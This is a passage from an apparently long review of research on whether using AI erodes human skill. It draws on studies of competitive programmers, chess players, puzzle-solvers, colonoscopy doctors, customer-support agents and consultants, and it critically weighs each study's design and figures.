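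Codeforces users who had never reached a final gained fewer rating points in open contests if their practice looked more like AI use. Each standard deviation increase in this resemblance went with a gain about 18 points smaller, while the average user gained about 300. Finalists showed no clear relationship. The difference between the two groups only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. Finalists were also more likely than other users to stop practising and so drop out of the data, and the difference almost disappears under the least favourable assumption about those finalists.

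At the university finals the relationship was reversed. Among people who had started competing after Copilot's release, those who had moved furthest towards the AI-like style were on more successful teams. Each standard deviation of movement was associated with about 0.16 more problems solved than the same movement among the longest-standing users. The newer contestants' teams solved 4.8 problems on average. The result is based on 67 of these newer contestants, and each score is for a team of three.

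Yao's explanation is that some people use AI in place of practice and others use it to practise better, which is close to the difference between delegation and assistance. Qualifying rounds without AI eliminate those who delegated, so the finalists are only people who benefited.

The study did not assign users to styles at random, and Yao's own checks give some reason to think that differences between users explain the loss in open contests. Users with the more AI-like style were weaker on average at the outset. Yao adjusted for their earlier ratings but had no data on motivation. More tellingly, users who moved towards the style over time did not gain less than those who stayed as they were, although they should have if the style itself harmed their skill.

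The good results among finalists have a similar weakness, because anyone badly harmed by AI would probably have failed to qualify. The finals therefore cannot show how practising with AI would affect an ordinary competitor. Yao accepts that the evidence does not establish that AI practice does long-run harm, or how large that harm would be.

Evidence from chess computers covers a longer period and is more encouraging. *Training with AI Competing Against Humans* (2023) examines more than 50,000 players in Western Europe and the Soviet Union and its successor states between 1970 and 2000, when chess computers became common. It starts from the premise that good human opponents are scarce and a computer can stand in for them. Yao cites an estimate by Gaessler and Piezunka that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. Players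 who practised against these computers still had to find their own moves, a task that the button in the twelve-week experiment took over.

### Heavy and light users

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, compared people who used an AI a lot with people who used it a little. Their experiment lasted only about an hour, so it can't show the effects of long-term practice, but it helps to show who asks for help. The participants, 132 American graduates, used clues to put six objects in the right order. They worked alone for 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without an AI, and then alone again. The AI was always right, and each request revealed where one or three of the objects belonged but slightly lowered the participant's score.

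In the last phase, heavy users, who had asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles, placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly and took 116 seconds per puzzle. Non-users with similar scores and speed at the start placed 4.99 correctly in 78 seconds. Light users placed 4.95 correctly, compared with 4.61 for the non-users matched to them, but that small advantage could be due to chance. The two groups were about equally fast.

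The researchers randomised access to the AI and how much each request revealed, but participants decided how often to ask. Matching people on their first scores doesn't make them equally motivated. Of the 72 people who never used the AI, 30 had access and chose not to ask. Some of those 30 may have been unusually determined, as may some of the people who ignored the AI in Liu and colleagues' fraction experiment. The two sets of matched non-users also differed from each other by 0.38 objects, nearly half the gap between heavy users and their matches.

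In the randomised comparison, however, people whose requests for help revealed three objects did about as well afterwards, on average, as people without AI. Within that group, the initially weaker solvers asked for help on 37% of puzzles, compared with 22% for the initially stronger ones. The weaker solvers also asked sooner, and the final gap between them and the stronger solvers was wider than in the group without AI. Weaker learners used AI more here, which is a reason to distrust simple comparisons of heavy users with everyone else.

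Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) dealt with part of this problem in a follow-up with 124 people, reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. They randomly assigned participants to lose either 0.10 or 0.18 points each time they requested help.

| | Requests per person | Time per puzzle afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 92 seconds |
| Cheap help | 6.7 | 112 seconds |
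| Expensive help | 3.3 | 87 seconds |

All three groups were equally accurate afterwards, but people who had been offered cheap help were slower. Because the price was set at random, this difference cannot be explained by weaker people choosing to use more AI. However, the evidence that the lower price led to more requests for help is weak, because a few people can change the average a lot in groups of about 40.

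After adjusting for initial ability, the researchers found that the share of time people spent working on a puzzle before asking for help predicted how much they improved, but the number of requests did not. Each extra minute of independent work in the 20-minute phase was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers later. People chose how long to try first, so this could again reflect persistence more than the effect of trying.

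Stronger players sometimes use AI more than weaker ones. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert studied 52,000 people on an online chess platform where players can have an AI review their games. Stronger players asked for reviews more often. Players mostly asked after doing well, although reviewing failures was associated with better play later and reviewing successes with worse play. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024), which presents the same research, includes a check on games against human opponents that found a small gain from reviewing losses and no clear harm from reviewing wins. Reviews may attract stronger players because players still do all the work during the game, while help in the middle of a puzzle attracts people who are stuck.

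### Regulating the help

The chess experiment changed both who decided when students got help and how much help they got. The button let students choose when to get help and gave them a complete answer, whereas the alerts only told them to look harder. Poulidis concludes that an AI tutor should decide when to help, because learners ask too often. But the result supports withholding answers, as the hint-giving tutor in the Turkish classrooms did, at least as well as it supports taking away the choice. A further experiment could separate the two effects with a button that requests an alert, or a platform that chooses when to reveal moves.

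Hamsa Bastani suggests making students wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting how many they can request in a session. The chess experiment tested neither, and the ten-minute delay in the Berlin trial did not clearly help. Charging for help looks more promising. In Wu and colleagues' follow-up, people charged the higher price later worked as fast as those who had never had an AI. The price mattered to them because they earned money for points, whereas a student with a free chatbot pays nothing for help.

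Software can also coach people on when to ask for help. Users of one such tool, described in *HelpCoach* (2026), improved by 1.9 points on a knowledge test, compared with 1.2 for users of an ordinary assistant, though the difference could be due to chance. One participant said that with ChatGPT they would simply have pasted in the code and pasted back the reply.

Since some chess students wanted "no tips", another approach might be to let learners set the limit themselves. A student could switch off the button before a game, when she isn't yet tempted by a difficult position, and it would stay off until the game ended. This would protect her practice while leaving the decision with her. She could still open another program, though, and none of these studies tested the approach.

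Teachers can also choose tasks that are harder to hand over to AI. Rismanchian and colleagues recommend setting more tasks like the graph problems, but warn that AI agents that can operate a web browser will make those easy to hand over too. Supervised exams do not have this weakness. But Yao's data cannot show how many people practise properly because they expect such an exam. A contest without AI could produce the same results by revealing who had already practised well.

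## Endoscopists before, during and after AI detection

The students, programmers and chess players in the previous experiments were still learning. The best-known evidence that AI erodes an established professional skill comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor guides a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and looks for growths (polyps) while slowly withdrawing it. Some polyps, called *adenomas*, can turn into cancer, and the doctor can usually remove them during the procedure.

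An endoscopist is the doctor who performs the examination. The doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates tend to develop fewer bowel cancers later, so hospitals treat the rate as a measure of quality.

AI detection software analyses the live camera picture and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor judges what is in the box and still has to find whatever the software misses. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with the software and 36.7% without it. Results in ordinary practice have varied. Zhou's own clinic at Stanford saw no benefit in a three-month trial and stopped using the software. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore,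 2026) describes a much larger study of American veterans' hospitals, in which detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals randomly chosen to receive the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others.

These figures show what doctors achieve when the software is available. The claim of deskilling is about what they achieve when it is off.

### A fall at four Polish centres

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that installed detection software in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the software was switched on or off automatically depending on the date. They compared unaided examinations from the three months before installation with unaided examinations from the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after installation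 so that the doctors had time to get used to the system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

Before the endoscopists started using AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 examinations done without AI (22.4%). This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). If the two groups of patients were alike, the endoscopists missed every adenoma in about 39 people (0.06 × 648) in whom they would earlier have found at least one.

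The idea that AI erodes medical skill has since become common in the press. In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) writes that deskilling seems to be starting in medicine and other fields, and cites a survey in which 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

### What else changed that winter

Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods, not two randomly chosen groups, so anything else that changed between autumn and winter could explain the fall.

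Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Venet Osmani suggests that the doctors may simply have been busier and more tired. But the study counted only diagnostic examinations, and the doctors no longer had screening examinations to do, so their total workload may have risen much less than the number of examinations in the study.

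A change in the patients is a more serious worry. People from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas than those the doctors saw in the autumn. The later patients were younger (a median of 59 instead of 62), which lowers detection, but more of them were men, which raises it. The adjustment covered both, but it grouped ages only as under 60 and 60 or over. Detection was 14.8% in the younger group and 35.6% in the older one, so age differences within each group could matter too. For 37% of patients, the researchers did not know the reason for the examination.

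Zhou points out that the paper does not make clear whether patients were assigned at random to examinations with or without AI once it was available. If staff had booked patients who were more likely to have adenomas on AI days, the unaided rate would have fallen without any change in the doctors. The study's figures count against this as the main explanation, because moving patients between days cannot lower the rate for all those days combined. The doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 examinations (25.3%) on AI days, and in 331 of 1,382 (24.0%) on AI days and other days combined. The combined rate is still more than four points below the autumn rate.

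In the pooled trials the software raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken these doctors from 28.4% to about 34%. Instead, their rate with the software was 25.3%, slightly lower than their rate without it a few months earlier, although that difference could be due to chance. The winter patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Or the doctors may have searched less thoroughly both with and without the software, and its on-screen boxes made up for about half of the resulting drop in detection. The data fit both explanations, and Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

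The fall was also very uneven. The later rates in this table follow from the totals that Budzyń and colleagues report for each centre.

| Centre | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, with the AI off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large falls at Centres 1 and 3 could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why results fell most at those two centres, but it would not lower the average of all four unless their combined results in the autumn had been unusually high by chance.

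The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% and the 14 men's from 25.2% to 22.4%, so the women account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. There is no obvious reason why AI detection should affect women more, and a few individuals may have had unusually high rates in the autumn before. The statistical model allowed for differences in doctors' usual rates, but apparently not for differences in how much those rates changed. If it didn't, the confidence interval is too narrow.

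### Lost skill or lapsed attention

Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Bainbridge expected plant operators' skills to decay from disuse, but the Polish doctors still worked without AI in almost half of their later examinations. Osmani doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

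One such habit would be waiting for a box to appear. Zhou describes an experiment with colonoscopy videos in which viewers' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the detection software was on. A doctor who searches this way can still judge every box correctly, and so seem in full control of the AI's suggestions, but will miss polyps that the software does not mark. The British breast-screening readers had the same problem with unmarked cancers. In colonoscopy, this habit would matter particularly for serrated lesions, another type of growth that can become cancer, because the veterans' hospitals found no more of them with the software than without it.

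van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares its title with the Polish paper, prefer to speak of "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn to other parts, such as making sure that every fold of the bowel comes into view. In their opinion this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong.

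The letter overstates the evidence in saying that the Polish study shows reallocation already happening, because nobody measured whether the doctors did anything else better. They found about as many advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, as before (0.063 per examination, compared with 0.062), but these are so rare that the true rate could have halved or risen by half.

The letter also recommends regular periods of work with the AI switched off, which is sensible if skills fade through disuse. But the Polish doctors already worked without AI about half the time, and if AI caused their fall in detection, those periods did not prevent it.

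The doctors may have lost a skill or stopped paying attention. A lost skill takes training to restore, while a habit of waiting for the AI's boxes might disappear soon after the AI is removed. The Polish study cannot show which happened, because it observed the doctors only while they still had AI on other days. Replying to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, three of its researchers call the study hypothesis-generating and ask for proper trials.

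### Three phases in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they had AI detection software, while they used it, and after they gave it up altogether. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Seven of them had performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies when they started, and the other six had performed more.

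The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Norway's national register records this figure because it does not depend on a laboratory report.

| Examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
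| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the software, but they did not keep a significant gain. The final rate of 36.3%, which would mean that they kept more than half of the gain, overstates what they kept. Three of the seven performed only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase, so the doctors who found many polyps counted for more in that phase's average. If each doctor had counted for as much as in the first phase, the final rate would have been about 30%. The odds ratio of 1.03, which takes account of who performed the examinations, indicates practically no change. The guided tutor in the Turkish classrooms had a similar result.

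The experienced doctors' performance did not measurably improve with the software or decline after it was removed. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that using the software made neither group better or worse at working without it.

This evidence is better than the Polish evidence in some ways, since each doctor performed more examinations and the researchers planned the comparison in advance. But it still compares different periods. For the inexperienced doctors, the last phase came on average 17 months after the first, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss of skill. An earlier study that Pedersen and colleagues cite found that trainees stop improving after about 300 colonoscopies. If so, there was little learning that could have hidden a loss. The inexperienced doctors' later patients were also older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, both of which make it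 easier to find a polyp. The odds ratios in the table do not correct for these differences.

For the experienced doctors, the change in patients had the opposite effect. Fewer patients came for a check-up after earlier polyps or cancer, and doctors find polyps in about half of such patients. Based on the detection rates for each type of patient, the shift in the reasons for examination would by itself have lowered the overall rate by about 0.6 percentage points, roughly half of the small drop from 28.3% to 27.2%.

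It is also unclear whether the experienced doctors relied on the software. It did not raise their detection rate, and some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing. Doctors who ignore an AI's boxes have no reason to search less carefully themselves, so their results are weak evidence of what would happen to colleagues who come to depend on it.

### A Japanese hospital and a dispute about cancers

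Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss of skill may be real but temporary. In the examinations that the researchers analysed, the Polish doctors averaged about 39 with AI each, and the experienced Norwegians about 181. If each examination with AI reduced skill a little, the Norwegians should have lost more, so these figures fit a temporary loss better than one that builds up with each use.

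A Japanese study makes the reconciliation harder to accept. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one hospital from 2021 to 2023. Half of its examination units had detection software, so the doctors kept working both with and without it, much as the Polish doctors did, but for three years instead of three months. The analysis covered 4,712 patients, half examined with AI and half without, matched on recorded characteristics. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53.

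Okumura and colleagues plotted a running total of each group's successes and failures, so that a lasting change would show up as a bend in the line. In examinations without AI, doctors who had started with detection rates of 25% or more continued to improve, and those who had started lower showed no significant change.

An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. That is generous for a study of one hospital whose team included developers of the software, as the editorial mentions. It also says the decline in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, but that study included only experienced ones. As in Norway, three years of ordinary learning could have offset a loss of skill, since no group of doctors went without AI throughout.

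In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East read the Japanese data differently. They point out that doctors found significantly more cancers in examinations without AI, and suggest that the software may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones.

In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's group reports 31 cancers without AI (1.8%) and 16 with it (0.7%). The cancers averaged about two centimetres, so the group thinks it more likely that the patients differed in some unrecorded way than that the software made doctors miss cancers.

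Each group had 2,356 patients, so 31 cancers would be 1.3% of patients, not 1.8%. The percentages would make sense as shares of the growths that doctors found. If so, the comparison is misleading, because software that finds many extra small growths lowers the share that are serious even if doctors miss nothing. Per patient, the most abnormal adenomas were about equally common (79 without AI and 72 with it), and the gap in cancers is smaller than the percentages suggest, though it remains.

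If the group's explanation is right, the matching did not make the patients fully alike. This does not affect the finding on skill, which depends on how unaided detection changed over time rather than on a comparison of the two groups. But if patients differed between rooms in unrecorded ways, they may also have differed between years.

### How far the results conflict

The odds ratio is 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.89) in the Polish study and 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12) for experienced doctors in the Norwegian one. The intervals overlap, and if both studies had measured the same effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide between the odds ratios about 7% of the time. At the low end of the Norwegian interval, a doctor who finds polyps in 28.3% of patients would then find them in about 23%. The Norwegian result is therefore compatible with no loss and with a loss of about five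 points, nearly as large as the Polish one.

The studies also measured slightly different things. Detection software mainly helps doctors find small growths, so a doctor who relies on it would probably start by overlooking small ones. The Polish rate includes adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian measure excludes all polyps under 5 millimetres and could entirely miss such a loss of skill. But a loss confined to tiny growths may do patients little harm. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has shown that the extra detection from AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

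Sánchez calls the Polish finding a "signal", his label for a result from a single study or from a design open to confounding. That seems right, because neither later study found a loss and the fall in Poland has several other possible causes. Colonoscopy is therefore not an established case of deskilling, though a modest loss remains possible, particularly while doctors keep switching between working with and without AI.

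Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that such a loss could have exaggerated the benefits of AI in randomised trials, if the doctors in those trials performed worse than usual when the software was off. The veterans' study avoids this problem because its comparison hospitals had no devices. Detection at the hospitals with devices still rose by about five points relative to the comparison hospitals (4.2 + 0.7). Patients whose doctor always has the software may therefore be better off, even if the doctor would do worse without it. They would lose that advantage if the system failed, for instance in a cyberattack.

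### A trial that could settle it

None of the three studies is a full removal test, because none includes doctors who never had the AI. A decisive trial would randomly assign some clinics to receive the software and others to continue without it. The clinics that received it would turn it off on randomly chosen days, revealed only after patients were booked, and remove it entirely after some months. Comparing unaided examinations between the two groups would remove the effects of season, changing patients and ordinary learning. If detection fell on the days without AI but recovered after the software was permanently removed, the cause would be lapsed attention rather than lost skill.

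The trial would need about 3,400 unaided examinations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 25%, and more in practice because examinations by the same doctor tend to have similar results. A trial of this size is feasible, since the veterans' study covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies by 816 endoscopists at randomly assigned hospitals. That study could have answered the question if the hospitals with the software had switched it off on random days. Doing so would have been easy to justify, because the American Gastroenterological Association makes no recommendation for or against the software.

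The trial would also need to record how long doctors spend looking, which the Polish study could not report. Doctors will know whether the software is on, and they may try harder if they think they are being tested. Routine records would therefore be better evidence than a special test.

The studies of trainees are much smaller. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better in independent examinations than those who trained conventionally, but it compared only six doctors. A randomised trial at the University of Thessaly, *Colonoscopy TRaining With or Without Artificial INtelligence Among Endoscopy Residents*, was recruiting ten trainees in early 2026. It will measure how many adenomas they miss after a year of training with or without the software, and again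 after the two groups have swapped. Its results will bear on how doctors acquire the skill, but studying those who learned it before the software existed will still require a separate trial.

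## Customer-support agents, consultants and other office workers

Companies have given AI assistants to thousands of office workers, including people in their first month on the job. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 human agents who provided technical support by text chat for a large American software company. Most worked in the Philippines and answered questions from small-business owners in the United States.

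An assistant that ran on a version of GPT-3 became available to 1,636 customer-support agents, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. It followed each chat and suggested replies and help pages, which only the agent could see. Agents could send, edit or ignore the suggestions.

Managers decided who got the AI assistant first, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each worker's results with changes among workers who did not yet have it. Access raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%, from about 2.0 to 2.3. People in their first month solved about 0.7 more problems an hour, but those with more than a year's experience saw no gain. New staff who had the assistant from the start reached 2.5 problems an hour after two months, while those who never had it took eight to ten months.

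The gains also varied with skill. The least skilled fifth of workers solved 36% more problems an hour. The most skilled fifth showed no clear gain, and they solved a slightly smaller share of problems and received slightly lower customer ratings.

### When the suggestions stopped

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the AI software's occasional outages, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, as an unplanned test of how people worked without it. If people had only been passing on the AI's suggestions, they should have lost their gains during an outage. If their own skills had faded, they should have become slower than they were before they had the AI.

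Chats were about 10% to 15% shorter with the assistant working than before it was introduced, and about 15% to 25% shorter during outages. In an outage, workers who had used the assistant for only a month were hardly faster than before they got it, while those who had used it for three months were clearly faster. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on skill, describes this as workers keeping part of their productivity gains.

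Oddly, the estimated gain was larger with the AI off than with it on. Reading suggestions takes time, as it did for the autocomplete writers, so some experienced workers may have been quicker without them. More likely, the outage estimates are imprecise or the outages coincided with easier chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

The outages have other weaknesses as a test. The researchers knew how long each chat lasted but not whether it solved the problem, and chats are also shorter when workers give up sooner. Workers who had logged in before a crash could sometimes keep their suggestions. The analysis covers periods when many chats had lost the AI, so some chats counted as unaided may have had its help. The suggestions also came back within hours, so the outages cannot show how people would manage without them for months.

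A severe loss of skill would probably still have made chats longer during the outages. There is no sign of such a loss in the outage data, and there is some evidence that people had learned from the assistant.

### Why this assistant may have taught people

The open chatbot in the Turkish classrooms also supplied ready-made answers, and students who practised with it learned less. One difference is that a support worker can reuse a good question about a failed login with the next customer, while a student who copies ½ as the answer to 5/6 − 1/3 can't use it for the next problem. Half of all chats were about either payroll and taxes or account access, so workers had many chances to reuse what they had seen. An assistant of this kind may not need to hold back answers the way guided tutors do.

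Workers also got immediate feedback on the AI's suggestions from customers' responses. The developer had given extra weight to top performers' chats when training the AI, so newcomers could learn their methods. Managers provided little coaching by comparison, reviewing a few chats a week and often telling people to work faster without explaining how. The assistant also made no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats, so everyone kept some practice at working alone.

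Workers who had followed the most suggestions in their first month became much faster during outages, while those who had followed the fewest did not improve. In the fraction experiment, by contrast, people who asked for answers did worst. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think workers learned by trying suggestions and seeing how customers reacted. But workers chose how many suggestions to follow, and experienced staff, who had less to learn, followed fewer at first. This could explain part of the difference.

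Workers followed 38% of the AI's suggestions on average. This figure shows little about how much control they kept over their decisions, because nobody recorded which suggestions were good. The software company's AI supplier also counted a typed reply as following the AI if it closely resembled the suggestion, even if the worker would have written it anyway.

The top performers followed more suggestions as the months passed, although the assistant slightly lowered the quality of their chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that skilled workers accept adequate suggestions when they could write better replies themselves. The AI learns from these workers' chats, so it could eventually have fewer good replies to learn from, though the researchers did not see it get worse during the study.

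Skilled workers elsewhere have been more selective. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, the weakest fifth of workers followed 39% of the AI's suggestions, compared with 18% for the strongest fifth.

### A business case designed to defeat the AI

A consultant who recommends a strategy gets much slower feedback than a support worker, and may never learn whether the advice was right. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports a randomised experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They used the April 2023 version of GPT-4.

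About half of the consultants did 18 small tasks to develop an idea for a new shoe, such as dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 was good at this kind of work. Consultants with access to GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and graders scored their answers about a third higher.

The other 373 consultants worked on a case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. They had to tell a chief executive which of the company's three brands had the most potential for growth. The right answer depended on details in the interview notes, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed. A consultant who only gave GPT-4 the instructions and files would probably choose the wrong brand.

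| | Chose the right brand | Average time | Persuasiveness of the recommendation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 min | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 min | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and training materials on how to use it | 60% | 26 min | 7.3 |

Most consultants without AI found the right brand, so most of those with AI must have had the skill to find it too. But about 19 in every 100 got it wrong with AI when they would have got it right alone. The consultants had reason to try hard, because their performance in the experiment could affect their bonuses, but unlike the paid participants in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, they got no feedback.

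The training materials seem to have made matters worse, though the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance. The materials showed people effective ways to use GPT-4, which may have made them trust it more.

A manager who took good writing as a sign of good analysis would have had trouble spotting the errors. Graders who did not know the right answer scored each recommendation for clarity and persuasiveness. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those without AI averaged 5.3, and AI raised the score by roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points. Wrong recommendations written with AI scored about 7, higher than the average of 6 for right ones written without it. The 5.3 average comes from only about 20 people, but AI also made right recommendations more persuasive.

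The experiment used a single case, chosen because GPT-4 failed at it, so it shows what can happen when an AI is wrong but not how often an AI is wrong in consulting. A current model could probably solve the case.

### Centaurs, cyborgs and self-automators

A follow-up study examined how the 244 consultants with AI had worked on the brand case. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) summarises their working paper, whose first author is Steven Randazzo. The researchers analysed nearly 5,000 exchanges with the AI and sorted the consultants by who decided what to do and who decided how to do it.

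| Style | Share of consultants | Who decided what to do | Who decided how | Expertise in the task | Expertise in using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 14% | Consultant | Consultant | Increased | Little gain |
| Cyborg | 60% | Consultant | Largely the AI | Little gain | Increased |
| Self-automator | 27% | AI | AI | No gain | No gain |

Centaurs did the analysis themselves and asked the AI for help with particular parts. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, gives the example of one who asked how to calculate a market's growth rate, then did the calculation in Excel. Cyborgs worked with the AI at every step, dividing the case into parts, questioning its answers and asking it to try again. Self-automators pasted in all the data and got a full answer in one or two exchanges. Of this group, 44% submitted the AI's text unchanged,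 and the rest made only superficial edits.

The centaurs used the AI as an assistant, and the self-automators delegated the case to it. The cyborgs are harder to classify because they examined the reasons for the recommendation, but often with help from the AI that had supplied those reasons. Some asked the AI to check its own work and accepted a wrong answer because its justification sounded so confident. They might have caught the error by going back to the interview notes.

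Centaurs chose the right brand most often. The published summaries give no percentages, but a range can be worked out from the original experiment, in which about 65% of the 244 consultants were right. Because centaurs did best, the cyborgs and self-automators together must have scored below 65%, but no lower than about 60%, which is the figure if all 34 or so centaurs were right. That is some 20 to 25 points below consultants who had no AI.

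That does not prove that working like a centaur prevents mistakes. The consultants chose their own styles, and those who already knew how to solve the case had less reason to hand it to the AI. A trial to test this would have to assign the styles at random, for example by giving some people an AI that explains methods but does not analyse the data.

The findings about expertise are less certain than those about accuracy. They come from chat logs and follow-up interviews, which Walsh describes in *3 ways to use AI*, rather than from a later case that the consultants had to solve alone. The case in the study took only about half an hour. In that time, a centaur could learn a formula and a cyborg could discover a better way to question the AI, but nobody's professional expertise would change much. The researchers say that self-automators experienced "no skilling", a failure to develop skills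 rather than a loss of existing ones (deskilling).

Self-automation may be more common in ordinary offices than among the consultants studied. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that the consultants were unusually diligent and knew that researchers were studying them. Employers could also miss self-automation if they count only acceptances. Candelon and colleagues point out that a cyborg who accepts a text after many revisions can then look identical to a self-automator who accepts the first draft.

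### What office workers report about their own thinking

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week to describe tasks they had done with it. Lee was at Carnegie Mellon University, and the other researchers were at Microsoft. The participants gave 936 usable examples and said they had thought critically in 59% of them.

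People were less likely to report critical thinking if they were confident that the AI could do the task. Each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, halved the odds. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task raised the odds by about 30%. General trust in AI made no clear difference once the analysis included confidence about the particular task. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, by contrast, general trust was the best predictor of who followed wrong answers, but that study measured behavior, while Lee and colleagues used self-reports.

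Lee and colleagues conclude that AI moves effort from doing a task to checking and guiding the AI's work. One lawyer, for example, used ChatGPT to find laws relevant to a case, then had to spend time verifying them because ChatGPT tended to make things up.

People's ratings of their effort support this only in part. They reported that evaluating and checking took less effort with AI in 55% of the examples they rated and more effort in 16%, compared with 79% and 5% for understanding and organising information. Checking therefore became a larger share of the remaining work, even though people reported that it took less effort in most cases.

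Their comments help explain why people may not check the AI's answers. Fifty-eight participants said the answers were hard to inspect, often because they didn't know enough about the subject. Forty-four mentioned lack of time, including a sales representative who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job. More training might help someone who can't judge an answer, but the sales representative would need a lower quota or more time. Another 11 said checking was not part of their job. One of them wrote marketing copy with ChatGPT and left colleagues to verify it, which is safe only if the colleagues do so.

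The survey cannot show that confidence in AI makes people think less, and Lee and colleagues say that their analysis does not establish causes. An easy task, such as tidying the wording of an email, could both make someone confident in the AI and require little thought. Lee and colleagues also found that participants sometimes confused making less effort with thinking less critically, especially when they were happy with the AI's answer.

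The survey did not check the quality of participants' thinking, and a person who reports careful thought may still have missed a serious error. To rate the change in effort, participants also had to imagine or remember doing the task without AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that reports of reduced effort describe people's experience and do not demonstrate a loss of skill, and the survey did not have participants do a task without AI.

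### Testing workers without the AI

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which participants had to work out the root cause of a problem, some of them with an AI assistant. Everyone then answered questions, without AI, about the material and the cause they had proposed. Less-educated participants who had used the AI did modestly better on these questions than similar participants who had worked without it. The researchers found no sign that using AI had harmed later performance at either level of education.

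The questions were about the task people had just finished, so someone who had found the right cause with the AI's help could repeat it. The test shows that AI users remembered something about that problem, unlike many of the students who built a web page with an agent. It does not show whether they could diagnose a new problem alone, and it came too soon to measure lasting skill.

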